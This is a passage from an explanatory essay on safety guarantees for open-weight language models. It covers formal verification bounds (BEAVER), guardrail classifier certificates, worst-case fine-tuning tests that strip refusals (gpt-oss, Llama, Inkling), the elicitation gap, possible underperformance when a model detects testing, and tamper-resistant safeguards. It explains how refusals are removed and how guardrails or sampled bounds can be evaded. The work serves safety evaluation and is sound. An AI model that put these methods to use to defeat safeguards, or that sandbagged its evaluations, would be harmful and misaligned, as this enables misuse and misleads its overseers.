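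But a developer needs to verify only one program, which doesn't require a procedure that works for all programs. If a program's only instruction is to print "hello", anyone can prove that it never prints "boom". The theorem also allows a verifier that sometimes returns "don't know". And a language model with a maximum response length has a finite number of possible responses, so in principle someone could check them all. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that, for such a model, their method, BEAVER, would compute the exact probability of a violation in a finite number of steps.

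The obstacle is the amount of computation required. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a model has more than $10^{165}$ possible responses of 32 tokens, too many for any computer to check. Rice's theorem becomes relevant when the response is itself a program, because it covers questions such as whether code is secure. A verifier can avoid this problem by checking for something simpler, such as known insecure patterns, but the certificate then covers only what was checked.

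### How BEAVER searches the responses

Nearly all of those $10^{165}$ responses are extremely improbable, so BEAVER examines the likely ones and tracks how much probability remains unexamined. Wadhwa and colleagues designed it with open-weight models in mind. It needs the model's next-token probabilities, which anyone with the weights can compute, and it assesses the model without any filter.

Let $P$ be the probability that the response to a particular prompt obeys a given rule. At the start, $P$ could be anything from 0 to 1. BEAVER then picks the most probable piece of text that it has not yet settled. If the text is unfinished, BEAVER runs the model once to get the probability of every possible next token, and replaces the text with all its continuations. If the text is a finished response, BEAVER applies the rule to it. After each step, the bounds are

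$$P_{LB} = \sum_{s \,\in\, \text{passed}} \mu(s), \qquad P_{UB} = 1 - \sum_{s \,\in\, \text{failed}} \mu(s)$$

where $\mu(s)$ is the probability of response $s$. The gap between the bounds is the total probability of everything still unsettled, which could go either way. BEAVER stops when every unsettled piece of text has a probability no higher than a chosen tolerance, $\epsilon$.

In a toy example, a model answers a request to list the files in a folder by writing a computer command. A rule forbids three strings, including the commands for deleting files and changing permissions. On its first run, the model assigns a probability of 0.60 to starting the response with the listing command, 0.15 to a harmless printing command and 0.12 to the deletion command, and spreads the rest over three other options.

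BEAVER follows the listing command first and finds two complete responses that obey the rule, with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.18, which raise the lower bound to 0.48. A complete printing command with a probability of 0.10 also obeys the rule and raises the lower bound to 0.58. Then a complete deletion command with a probability of 0.09 breaks the rule, and the upper bound falls to 0.91. Each unfinished response now has a probability below the tolerance of 0.08, so BEAVER stops after eight runs of the model. This proves that $P$ lies between 0.58 and 0.91.

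BEAVER can often prove a violation before a response is complete. Because the rule forbids the deletion command anywhere in a response, a response that begins with it has already failed, whatever comes next. BEAVER can immediately count the full 0.12 as a violation, along with 0.05 for the permissions command, which lowers the upper bound to 0.83. BEAVER can confirm that a response follows the rule only once the response is complete, since until then the next word may still break the rule.

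Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method that explores the responses one run at a time can reach a given tolerance $\epsilon$ with fewer runs of the model than BEAVER. BEAVER needs one run for each unfinished text with a probability above $\epsilon$. The probabilities of texts of the same length add up to at most 1, so fewer than $1/\epsilon$ of them can be above $\epsilon$. With a maximum length of $L$ tokens, the total is below $L/\epsilon$, or 32,000 runs for 32 tokens and a tolerance of 0.001. In the experiments, BEAVER needed far fewer, about 1,100 runs per prompt for computer code and 540 for toxicity.

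### What BEAVER could and couldn't certify

The experiments covered five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion weights. Besides the email and toxicity rules, Wadhwa and colleagues used a code task, in which the model had to continue a program from just before a line that a benchmark labels insecure. They combined each request with instructions meant to provoke bad behaviour, and drew 300 of these prompts for each task. A prompt counts as risky if more than 10 per cent of the model's responses to it break the rule, and as safe if 10 per cent or fewer do. If the bounds are too wide to tell, the prompt is left unclassified.

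| Model | Toxicity: risky / safe / open | Insecure code: risky / safe / open | Average bounds on the share of non-toxic responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54 / 142 / 104 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 68% to 91% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 281 / 1 / 18 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 3% to 32% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 262 / 0 / 38 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 0% to 39% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 93 / 74 / 133 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 57% to 79% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279 / 1 / 20 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 2% to 24% |

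BEAVER is impressive at proving that models misbehave. On toxicity, it certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a method based on random sampling, using less than a quarter of the computation. Checking a prompt took about two minutes, and all 300 prompts for a task took under 25 minutes on one high-end graphics chip, or on two chips for the largest model. The email task was faster and gave much more precise results, because the responses are short and only a few are likely. For Qwen3-4B, BEAVER found that between 51.3 and 51.7 per cent of responses kept the listed addresses private, so nearly half leaked one.

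The results are much weaker as evidence of safety. A "safe" prompt can still produce a toxic response one time in ten, which few people would accept as a guarantee. Wadhwa and colleagues could have chosen a stricter threshold, but most of the bounds are too wide to meet one. Narrowing them takes a lot of computation. For Qwen3-4B on the code task, cutting the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 took 28 times as many runs of the model and reduced the average gap only from 0.39 to 0.15.

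Part of the difficulty is that a model can say something harmless in many ways. In a separate experiment, Wadhwa and colleagues tested a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers. In 301 cases, the working on a toxic request ended with a decision to refuse. BEAVER certified the answer as risky in 9 of those cases and as safe in one. Nearly all the rest stayed undecided because the model could phrase its refusal in many ways, each too improbable for BEAVER to examine. BEAVER might therefore never certify a model that always refused but rarely used the same words.

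Longer responses make this worse. Suppose the most likely token at each step has a probability of 0.8. After 31 tokens, the most likely text has a probability of $0.8^{31}$, which is just under 0.001. If all the responses to a prompt are longer than that, BEAVER with a tolerance of 0.001 stops before completing any of them, and the lower bound on good responses stays at zero. BEAVER might still prove that the prompt is risky if violations turn up early enough. The experiments stopped at 32 tokens, while useful instructions for a dangerous laboratory procedure would take hundreds.

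The bounds also depend on how the software chooses tokens. When Wadhwa and colleagues had Qwen3-4B always choose the most likely token, no prompts stayed open, and the verdict changed on 163 of the 300 code prompts. Even with identical settings, the computed probabilities varied slightly between runs, which changed between three and six verdicts out of 300. BEAVER's proofs are therefore exact only for the probabilities computed in a particular run. Hatfield-Dodds was right that limited precision matters, although the effect was small here.

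### Harms too rare to sample

With a tolerance of 0.001, BEAVER can miss a harmful response that comes up once in a million runs. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) addresses these rare responses. Its method explores the same tree of possible responses in a different order, using differences in the model's internal activity on examples of harmful and harmless responses to steer the search towards branches that look harmful.

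Each time the search finds a harmful response, it adds that response's exact probability to a running total. This total is a lower bound on the true probability of harm, because it counts only the harmful responses the search has found. If the internal signal is a poor guide, the search finds less and the bound is less useful, but still valid.

The experiments used Microsoft's Phi-4 and two versions of Meta's Llama, with 3 and 8 billion weights. In one experiment, Nazeri and colleagues gave the 3-billion-weight model a request for dangerous information and allowed each method 1,000 tokens. Random sampling found nothing harmful, and the standard statistical formula put the probability of harm between 0 and 5.2 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The guided search proved that the probability was at least 4 in 10 million. The upper bound is therefore more than 100,000 times the lower one.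 For Phi-4 the range was far wider, from about 2 in 100 trillion to 26 per cent. Each experiment took about an hour on a single graphics chip.

Only the upper end of that range could support a claim of safety, and it comes from ordinary sampling. It is so high because 1,000 tokens allow very few responses, roughly 70 from the Llama model and a dozen from Phi-4. The lower end proves that a harmful response is possible, which was already accepted for most models. But such a proof would be enough to refute a guarantee of "never", and the search also finds the response itself, which the developer can use in further safety training.

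The rule in this experiment was crude, since it flagged any response that contained one of three terms. One response it counted as harmful listed the finished substance as one of its own ingredients, so it would not have helped anyone make it. The rule would also have missed expert instructions that avoided the three terms.

Wadhwa and colleagues built a version of this method and compared it with BEAVER on 50 toxicity prompts for Gemma-3-12B. With the same budget, BEAVER certified 47 prompts as risky and the other method certified 20. The threshold for risk favoured BEAVER, though, because violations had to make up more than a tenth of the responses, and the other method is best at finding much rarer violations. The other method can't certify a prompt as safe on any budget, because it gives no upper bound on the rate of violations.

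### Certifying a filter instead of the model

Many developers put a guardrail classifier in front of a model. This is a smaller program, often a language model itself, that scores each prompt for harmfulness and blocks those above a threshold. A classifier outputs one number instead of a long text, so it should be easier to verify. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) trained three classifiers to detect toxic prompts. They built two on the small, older models BERT and GPT-2, and the third on a version of Llama with 8 billion weights.

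The researchers did not attempt to verify a whole classifier. Its earlier layers turn the prompt into a long list of numbers, $x$, and the final layer turns this list into a score between 0 and 1:

$$f(x) = \sigma(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \cdots + w_dx_d + b)$$

Here $\sigma$ is an increasing S-shaped function. Kezins and colleagues ran 10,000 toxic prompts through the earlier layers, drew a box around the resulting points, and asked whether every point in the box scores above the threshold. Checking one corner is enough, because the score is lowest where each $x_i$ takes its smallest value in the box if $w_i$ is positive and its largest if $w_i$ is negative.

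Suppose there are only two numbers, with $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = 0$, and the box runs from 1 to 3 in the first direction and from 0 to 1.5 in the second. The worst corner is $(1, 1.5)$, where the sum is 0.5 and the score is 0.62. The classifier therefore catches everything in the box if the threshold is 0.48, but not if it is 0.80. The real calculation uses longer lists but is just as simple and takes negligible compute.

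All three classifiers failed this test, whether Kezins and colleagues drew one large box or several smaller ones. Failing doesn't by itself prove that a classifier misses real toxic prompts, because a box in hundreds or thousands of dimensions has corners that real prompts may never reach. But the classifiers also missed some of the researchers' own toxic examples, which scored between 0.002 and 0.070, well below any threshold the researchers used. No box containing those examples could have passed.

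They then replaced the boxes with bell-shaped probability distributions fitted to the same points, and calculated how much of each distribution lay above the threshold. The share was 90 per cent for GPT-2, 80 per cent for Llama and 55 per cent for BERT. Lowering BERT's threshold from 0.48 to 0.13 raised its share to 100 per cent, but at that setting BERT also blocked 59 of 100 harmless test prompts.

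The 80 per cent figure for Llama is hard to interpret. On an ordinary test, this classifier caught all 100 toxic prompts and wrongly blocked only three harmless ones, by far the best result of the three classifiers. Its cloud left out correlations between the numbers because fitting them all would have taken too much data. The figure may therefore reflect a poor fit as much as a poor classifier. This kind of certificate applies to the cloud, so somebody still has to show that real toxic prompts follow it.

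The certificates don't cover any kind of harm that was missing from the examples, such as help with weapons. They also don't cover the classifier's earlier layers, which determine where a prompt lands, so an attacker could look for a wording that lands outside the region. Even a perfect certificate would be of little use for a published model, because anyone running their own copy can switch the classifier off.

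### Ten thousand tests without a failure

Random sampling avoids most of these restrictions. It works for responses of any length, with any rule that a person or program can apply, and it doesn't require access to the weights. What it gives up is certainty. Suppose that a model fails with probability $p$ on each trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that 10,000 clean trials leave plausible, set this chance to 5 per cent:

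$$(1-p)^{10{,}000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/10{,}000} \approx 0.0003$$

If the true rate were any higher than 3 in 10,000, a clean run would have been less than 5 per cent likely. The tester can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is no higher than that. In general the bound is about $3/n$. (The formula that Nazeri and colleagues use gives 3.7 in 10,000, because it divides the 5 per cent between an upper and a lower bound.)

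Ten thousand tests without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of 3 in 10,000. For a popular model, which may answer 100 million requests, that rate would mean 30,000 failures, though the true number could be much lower, even zero. To show that 100 million uses should produce no more than one failure on average, the tester would need about 300 million trials without a failure. At one minute per response, a person would need about 570 years to judge them all, working without a break.

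Automatic judges are much faster, but their mistakes affect the bound. If the judge misses a tenth of failures at random, the bound rises only from 3 to about 3.3 in 10,000. But if it always misses one kind of harm, the trials provide no bound on that harm, however many are run.

The trials also have to be independent draws from the situation the guarantee describes. Asking 50 questions 200 times each gives 10,000 responses but very little evidence about any other question. A developer who wants a bound on failures in everyday use has to sample from the prompts users will write. Nobody has those prompts before release, so the developer has to use prompts written for an earlier model or make them up.

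A low failure rate also looks different to someone who is trying to get a failure. Suppose that a particular request produces a harmful response only once in 10,000 attempts. A person who repeats it 10,000 times gets at least one such response with probability

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.63$$

After 30,000 attempts, the chance of getting at least one harmful response is 95 per cent. The provider of a hosted model could notice somebody sending the same dangerous request thousands of times and close the account. Somebody who has downloaded the model needs only computing time and a way to pick out the harmful response. Picking it out can take considerable effort if recognising a correct answer requires expertise, but a program can check whether computer code works.

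### Average prompts and chosen prompts

A sampled bound describes an average over prompts. If $p(x)$ is the chance that prompt $x$ leads to a failure, and $D(x)$ is how often that prompt comes up in the tested population, then the test puts a limit on

$$\bar{p} = \sum_x D(x)\,p(x)$$

An attacker cares about the prompt with the highest $p(x)$ rather than this average. An average of 3 in 10,000 could mean that every prompt fails 0.03 per cent of the time, or that 0.03 per cent of prompts always fail and the rest never do. Ten thousand random tests can't distinguish these two models, but an attacker who finds one of the bad prompts in the second model can make it fail every time he uses that prompt.

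The average failure rate does limit how common bad prompts can be. If it is at most 0.0003, then prompts on which the model fails at least half the time can make up no more than 0.06 per cent of the tested population, since a larger share would push the average above 0.0003. That could still be 60,000 prompts out of 100 million, and an attacker needs only one. The attacker may also use a prompt that never occurs in the tested population, such as a long string of apparently random characters. $D(x)$ is then zero, so the bound places no limit on $p(x)$.

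People who have the weights are also better at finding such prompts, because they can calculate how each change of wording affects the model's probabilities and keep adjusting the wording in private. Drawing the test prompts from known attacks helps to some extent. Wadhwa and colleagues did so, and concluded with 95 per cent confidence that at least 42 per cent of the prompts in their email population were risky for every one of the five models. This is solid evidence of how bad the models are, but it doesn't put an upper limit on the danger, because the calculation counts open prompts as not risky and the next attacker may use a method that isn't in the population.

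A guarantee against attackers would have to bound $p(x)$ for every possible prompt. None of these certificates does that for a language model. BEAVER handles one prompt at a time, and there are even more possible prompts than responses.

### Once the weights change

Every certificate here applies to one set of weights. Anyone can confirm that they have the right file by comparing its cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the contents, with that of the certified file. The proof no longer applies if someone fine-tunes the model or rounds its weights to run it on a cheaper computer. The altered model may still behave well, but the certificate provides no evidence either way.

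A certificate for one model does not necessarily cover copies with slightly changed weights, because small differences in token probabilities multiply over the length of a response. If a modification makes each token in some harmful response 10% more likely, the probability of a 32-token response grows by a factor of $1.1^{32}$, or about 21. A response that came up once in a million runs then comes up about once in 47,000. Over 200 tokens, the factor is about 190 million. Fine-tuning that removes refusals can cause much larger changes, such as making "Sure" thousands of times more likely as the first word.

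An honest user who modifies a model can run the verification again. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that developers publish certified results alongside a model, so that adopters can recompute them for the prompts they expect to receive. A company that fine-tunes a model for customer service could then check whether it has started to leak email addresses. This would not stop someone who modifies the model to cause harm, because that person has no reason to run the verification. To address that risk, developers have to find out before release what the altered model would be able to do, and the most direct way is to make such modifications themselves.

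## Worst-case fine-tuning tests before release

In a worst-case fine-tuning test, a developer's own staff act as attackers. They take the model they intend to publish, remove its refusals, train it further in a dangerous field, give it tools such as a web browser, and measure what it can do. They then run the same tests on models that are already available. If the altered model does no better than those, publishing it gives attackers little they don't already have.

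The argument depends on the testing team being better at modifying the model than the attackers. Nobody can try every modification, so failing to bring out an ability shows only that one team couldn't do it. But if the team had more skill, data and money than the attackers in the threat model, those attackers would probably fail too. Tse and colleagues write that such simulations give "tighter upper bounds" on what someone could extract from the weights, but this holds only for attackers weaker than the team. Strictly speaking, the simulations give a better lower bound, because any ability the team brings out is certainly there, while others may stay hidden.

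A good result therefore supports only the claim that, on the day of release, an attacker with no more than the stated resources gains little from this model that other models don't already offer. This concerns marginal risk and doesn't show that the model is safe, since the other models may be dangerous too.

### What refusals hide

Developers of open-weight models have usually tested only the version they were about to publish, with its refusals intact. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured how misleading this can be. Their toolkit, free software from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, scores a model on its accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions chosen to track knowledge relevant to weapons, and on the share of openly dangerous requests it complies with. The product of these scores is a rough measure of "effective dangerous capabilities",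 and the safety gap is how much this product rises when someone removes the safeguards.

The table gives the biology results for Meta's Llama 3 models before and after a short round of fine-tuning against refusals.

| Billions of weights | Correct answers | Compliance as released | Compliance after fine-tuning | Product as released | Product after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 2% | 58% | 0.01 | 0.33 |
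| 3 | 66% | 3% | 70% | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 73% | 0% | 73% | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| 70 | 82% | 18% | 78% | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| 405 | 85% | 3% | 80% | 0.03 | 0.68 |

Judging by the released versions, the largest model is about as harmless as the smallest, but without the refusals it scores twice as high. The gap generally grows with model size, though not at every step, because the 70-billion-parameter model refused less to begin with. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family shows the same trend among its larger models. Its smallest model already complied with 74 per cent of the biology requests, so fine-tuning had few safeguards to remove and made the model less capable.

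These products are hard to interpret as measures of danger. A model that guessed at random among the four options and complied with every request would score 0.25, so 0.33 is not very alarming. Dombrowski and colleagues also point out that the product is too high if models do worse on dangerous questions than on the harmless substitutes. The evidence is firmer that the Llama models' refusals had concealed knowledge without removing it, because fine-tuning barely changed their accuracy. When the researchers fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model on a few harmless examples, its compliance with the biology requests rose from 0 to 74 per cent. An honest company could therefore publish a customised copy without realising that the copy had lost its safeguards.

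### OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss

Removing refusals reveals what a model already knows. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI also tried to teach gpt-oss-120b more before its release. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. To play this attacker, they used OpenAI's most effective reinforcement learning methods, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score.

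The researchers first cut the model's refusals to nearly zero with little loss of general ability. For biology, they then trained it to answer questions using a web browser and gave it extra practice at finding errors in laboratory protocols, where it was furthest behind human experts. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which contestants break into deliberately vulnerable software to find a hidden piece of text. They left out a third risk that OpenAI tracks, AI systems improving themselves, because they thought the model was far from dangerous in that area and fine-tuning was unlikely to change that.

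For comparison, the study used three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) to represent what attackers could already download. It also used OpenAI's closed model o3, because OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open-weight models | Against o3 |
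|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | About equal to Kimi K2 | One point better |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 | Worse |
| Long answers about the stages of an attack | No clear difference from any of the three | Worse |
| Diagnosing faults in unpublished protocols | Clearly better | Worse |

The fine-tuned model scored higher than the human experts on long written answers but did worse than experts at debugging protocols, even after the extra training. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, helped run four more tests. On those, the fine-tuned model averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

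The cybersecurity training had little effect. The score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and o3 remained ahead. No model, including o3, broke into any of the five simulated computer networks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused a cybersecurity task, so there were no refusals to remove. The fine-tuned version did not use its browser in 74 per cent of attempts. Most of its failures had little to do with security, since it misjudged how long commands would take, mishandled its tools or gave up on promising ideas. Three other ways of improving its performance added no more than four percentage points.

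An attacker can also try repeatedly. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75 per cent of them at least once. That many attempts would probably expose someone attacking a live system, but may not deter a well-funded group searching for flaws in a copy of the software on its own machines.

The team concluded that release would add little risk, though it might slightly increase what open-weight models could do in biology. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. The test was serious for its date because the team deliberately trained the model for the harm it feared and measured the result, instead of assuming that refusals would hold.

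The weakest part of the argument is its standard for "High" capability. METR (2025), an independent evaluator, reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI would consider only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17 suggestions, and OpenAI says it adopted nine. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six most urgent ones but only partly addressed the sixth, a request for clear criteria for "High" capability. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them or explain how it chose them. Outsiders can therefore see that the fine-tuned model mostly scored below o3, but they can't tell how far either model was from the level that would have worried OpenAI.

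METR also notes that OpenAI did not ask it to consider attackers with more resources than the study assumed. For example, a biology start-up might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate reasons and publish the result, giving everyone a more capable model than OpenAI tested.

### Inkling's narrower test

Thinking Machines also combined a fine-tuning study with a comparison, but tested more kinds of harm. Its internal tests of Inkling and Inkling-Small covered weapons and cyberattacks, other misuse, and harmful prompts in text, images and audio across 17 languages. It paired the harmful prompts with similar-looking harmless ones. Of the four outside organisations, FAR.AI looked for dangerous abilities in weapons and cybersecurity, Scale AI tested for general misuse, Handshake AI examined risks to vulnerable users, and Apollo Research looked for behaviour such as scheming and sabotage. None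 of the four reported a meaningful increase in risk over existing open-weight models.

The versions of Inkling fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests gave no new help with weapons or cyberattacks and stayed comparable to other open-weight models. This finding supports a weaker claim than OpenAI's because the training only removed refusals, whereas the gains in OpenAI's biology study came partly from training with a browser. The post also gives no scores, so a reader can't tell whether Inkling was well below the best existing models or level with them.

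Thinking Machines went further than OpenAI in one respect, by considering whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or how easily it can be customised, would make harmful abilities easier to use without increasing them. Wallace and colleagues list ease of fine-tuning among the factors they didn't measure. Two models with equal scores can differ a good deal in how much work an attacker has to do. Thinking Machines adds that neither model is at the frontier and that its approach will have to change as later models get closer.

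### The elicitation gap

Bringing out a model's full ability is called elicitation, and the elicitation gap is the difference between what a tester achieves and what a competent attacker could achieve on the same budget. Let $S(M)$ be the score the tester gets from model $M$, and $g(M)$ the gap. If $N$ is the new model and $B$ the best existing one, the true difference between them is

$$\big[S(N) - S(B)\big] + \big[g(N) - g(B)\big]$$

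The tester sees only the measured scores, not how much an attacker could add to them. In an invented example, a new model scores 60 after the tester fine-tunes it, and an attacker could add another 5 points. An existing model scores 55 without fine-tuning, and an attacker could add 12. The new model seems to lead by 5 points, but an attacker could reach 67 with the existing model and only 65 with the new one, so releasing the new model adds no risk on this measure.

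OpenAI's study probably erred in this direction. It fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the three open-weight rivals, so it likely exaggerated how much gpt-oss added. This difference in treatment, which Wallace and colleagues acknowledge, makes their conclusion about marginal risk more convincing, but it doesn't support an absolute claim. To show that a model stays below some danger threshold, a developer has to know $g(N)$, because no comparison with another model will cancel it out.

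There are good reasons to think that $g(N)$ was above zero. Wallace and colleagues describe their training data as relatively small and incomplete, with plenty of cryptography puzzles but no previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model only basic tools, although earlier research had found that teams of cooperating AI agents perform better. They also did not restore the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

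The test's result also depends on the method used to remove refusals. When Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest Llama to stop it refusing requests, the quality of its answers to trivia questions fell from 80 to 58 per cent. Another method left the quality about the same. A team that knew only the first method would have produced a less capable model than an attacker could, and might have underestimated the risk. Casper and colleagues still list such tests among the open technical problems for open-weight models.

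A model might also do worse because it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) examined 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion weights. Internal signals that distinguish a test from ordinary use grew stronger with model size, in a regular mathematical pattern. This gives developers another reason to fine-tune instead of relying on prompts, though it doesn't show that any of the models hid an ability. Training that rewards high scores should work against a tendency to underperform, provided the model sometimes produces a success to reward.

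### Improvements after release

Even if a developer almost closes the elicitation gap by the day of release, it can reopen while the released weights stay the same, because attackers learn better ways of training and using them. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in OpenAI's biology result to removing refusals and to the browser. A better search tool might therefore make the model more capable without further fine-tuning.

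The worst case for an open-weight model can also get worse after its release, when another company launches a stronger model. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) found that the outputs of a stronger closed model can make an open-weight model more capable of harm, even with the closed model's safeguards in place.

Tse and colleagues recommend that developers repeat the relevant tests after a material change in the training data, training methods, architecture, tools or form of release. For open weights, it would make sense to repeat them after changes made by outsiders too, such as a much cheaper method of fine-tuning. A bad result could at least warn the people who have to defend against the model.

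### A baseline that keeps rising

In January 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported a high-level consensus that people should judge openness by its marginal risk. This is reasonable for a developer deciding whether to release one model openly, but only if the comparison with existing alternatives is fair.

A closed model is a poor baseline for marginal risk even if it has the same abilities, because its provider can still restrict misuse. OpenAI tested a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what an attacker could get by bypassing its safeguards. That is a high estimate of what attackers can get from a hosted service, so matching o3 would not by itself have shown that release added no risk. The comparison with downloadable models was more relevant.

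That baseline can change within weeks. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio's analysis, which had to use DeepSeek R1-0528. By 2026, Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cybersecurity and biology tasks, according to an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI described in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the evaluation's offensive cybersecurity or sensitive biology tasks. A developer who used GLM-5.2 as the baseline could publish a far more capable model than gpt-oss and still truthfully say that the release added nothing to what was already available.

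The developers who set the baseline may not have tested their own models properly. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four evaluation practices the paper proposes for such models, and most met none. A poorly tested release can therefore lower the standard for careful developers who release models later.

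Even careful releases can add up to something dangerous. Suppose that the cheapest way to carry out some attack costs 20 million dollars, and that every developer makes sure its release lowers the cost by no more than 10 per cent. After 14 releases, the attack costs

$$20 \times 0.9^{14} \approx 4.6 \text{ million dollars}$$

Each developer has kept its promise, but people with less than a quarter of the original budget can now carry out the attack. Wallace and colleagues give the same warning about their own method, and say that developers should also consider absolute risk. One remedy is to compare each new model with what was available on a fixed date, so that the assessment counts the total of the small increases. Developers would also need to agree not to exceed a set limit on that total, whatever their competitors have released.

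We may already be near or past that limit. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that existing models could guide motivated users towards developing biological weapons. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's judgement that o3 was below the "High" level. However, OpenAI's definition is about novices, and Brent and McKelvey may have different users in mind. If they are right, a new model could add no risk over the baseline and still be unsafe.

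### Adding a margin and an expiry date

A developer who wanted to turn such a test into something closer to a guarantee could require the altered model to score well below a danger threshold. Let $T$ be the threshold, $S$ the best score after fine-tuning, and $u$ an allowance for statistical error. Let $g_0$ be an allowance for what the testers missed, and $r$ the number of points that outside improvements might add each month. The model should then stay below the threshold after $t$ months if

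$$S + u + g_0 + rt < T$$

which makes the expiry date

$$t^* = \frac{T - S - u - g_0}{r}$$

With an invented threshold of 60, a score of 40 and allowances of 3 and 5 points, the margin is 12 points. At an improvement of half a point a month, the assurance lasts 24 months. If the score were 50, it would last 4 months.

The formula's accuracy depends on its allowances, $g_0$ and $r$, and nobody yet has reliable figures for them. Researchers could start by applying today's methods to models released a year or two ago and measuring how much the scores rise. Old open-weight models suit this well because their files are still available and haven't changed. Past improvement would be an imperfect guide, since one breakthrough can add more than years of steady progress, so a cautious developer would use the largest recorded jumps rather than the average.

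The developer also has to set the threshold before seeing the score. METR suggests publishing concrete thresholds, or at least showing them to outside reviewers, before each evaluation. Tse and colleagues recommend treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower measured capability than a hosted one. This would create a safety margin, though they don't say how large it should be.

An expiry date on a safety claim means less for a published model than for a hosted one, because the developer can then only stop vouching for copies that remain in use. The safety margin therefore has to last as long as the model is useful to attackers. That period may be short if better models soon become downloadable, but only because attackers would then have more dangerous models to use.

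Margins are most convincing when the altered model entirely lacks a necessary skill. Wallace and colleagues note that a low score on their cybersecurity tests strongly suggests that a model lacks something an attacker needs, though a high score would not prove that it was dangerous. In August 2025, gpt-oss could not get through an easy simulated network without hints. In April 2026, as Thinking Machines recounts, Anthropic reported that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities and written working attacks without human guidance. Once an open-weight model can do that, it will fail any honest worst-case test, and a developer who still wants to publish it will need safeguards that survive fine-tuning.

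## Safeguards trained to resist fine-tuning

At each step of fine-tuning, the software adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the answers in a small batch of examples more likely. A few steps are often enough to remove ordinary refusals. A safeguard is tamper-resistant if removing it takes far more steps, or more skill and computing power than most attackers have. The aim is to raise $F$, the resources an attacker needs to modify the model, while leaving the model just as useful to everyone else. Casper and colleagues call this a core strategy for open-weight models, although they report that fine-tuning has consistently undone the leading methods within dozens of steps.

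Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that a developer could easily make a model resist fine-tuning by overwriting its weights with random noise, but the model would then be useless. A fair test therefore has to measure how useful the model remains as well as how well it resists fine-tuning. Researchers have mostly tried to protect refusals and "unlearning", which is further training meant to make a model forget a subject.

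### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues called their method Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR. They assumed an attacker who can change the weights freely but has enough compute for only about 1,000 to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. They reasoned that anyone with enough compute for a large fraction of the original training could train an unprotected model instead.

TAR starts with a model that has already been through unlearning, which at this stage is still easy to reverse. The software then makes a copy of the model and attacks it with 64 steps of harmful fine-tuning. It measures how much the attacked copy has recovered, and adjusts the original weights in the direction that would have left the copy more ignorant. For the main experiments, the researchers repeated this 750 times with varying attacks. In symbols, TAR looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise

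$$\lambda_{TR}\;\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[L_{TR}(a(\theta))\big] \;+\; \lambda_{retain}\,L_{retain}(\theta)$$

Here $a(\theta)$ is the model after a simulated attack $a$, and $\mathbb{E}_a$ is the average over attacks. $L_{TR}$ is low when the attacked copy still can't produce the forbidden material, and $L_{retain}$ is low when the unattacked model still handles ordinary text well. The two $\lambda$s weight these two terms. For biology, Tamirisa and colleagues weighted $L_{TR}$ four times as heavily as $L_{retain}$.

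The choice of $L_{TR}$ mattered a great deal. An earlier approach rewarded a model for making the attacker's training go badly, but this disrupted the attack for only a few steps before the attacker recovered. TAR instead rewards the attacked copy for spreading its probability evenly over the possible next tokens, which hindered the simulated attacker for all 64 steps.

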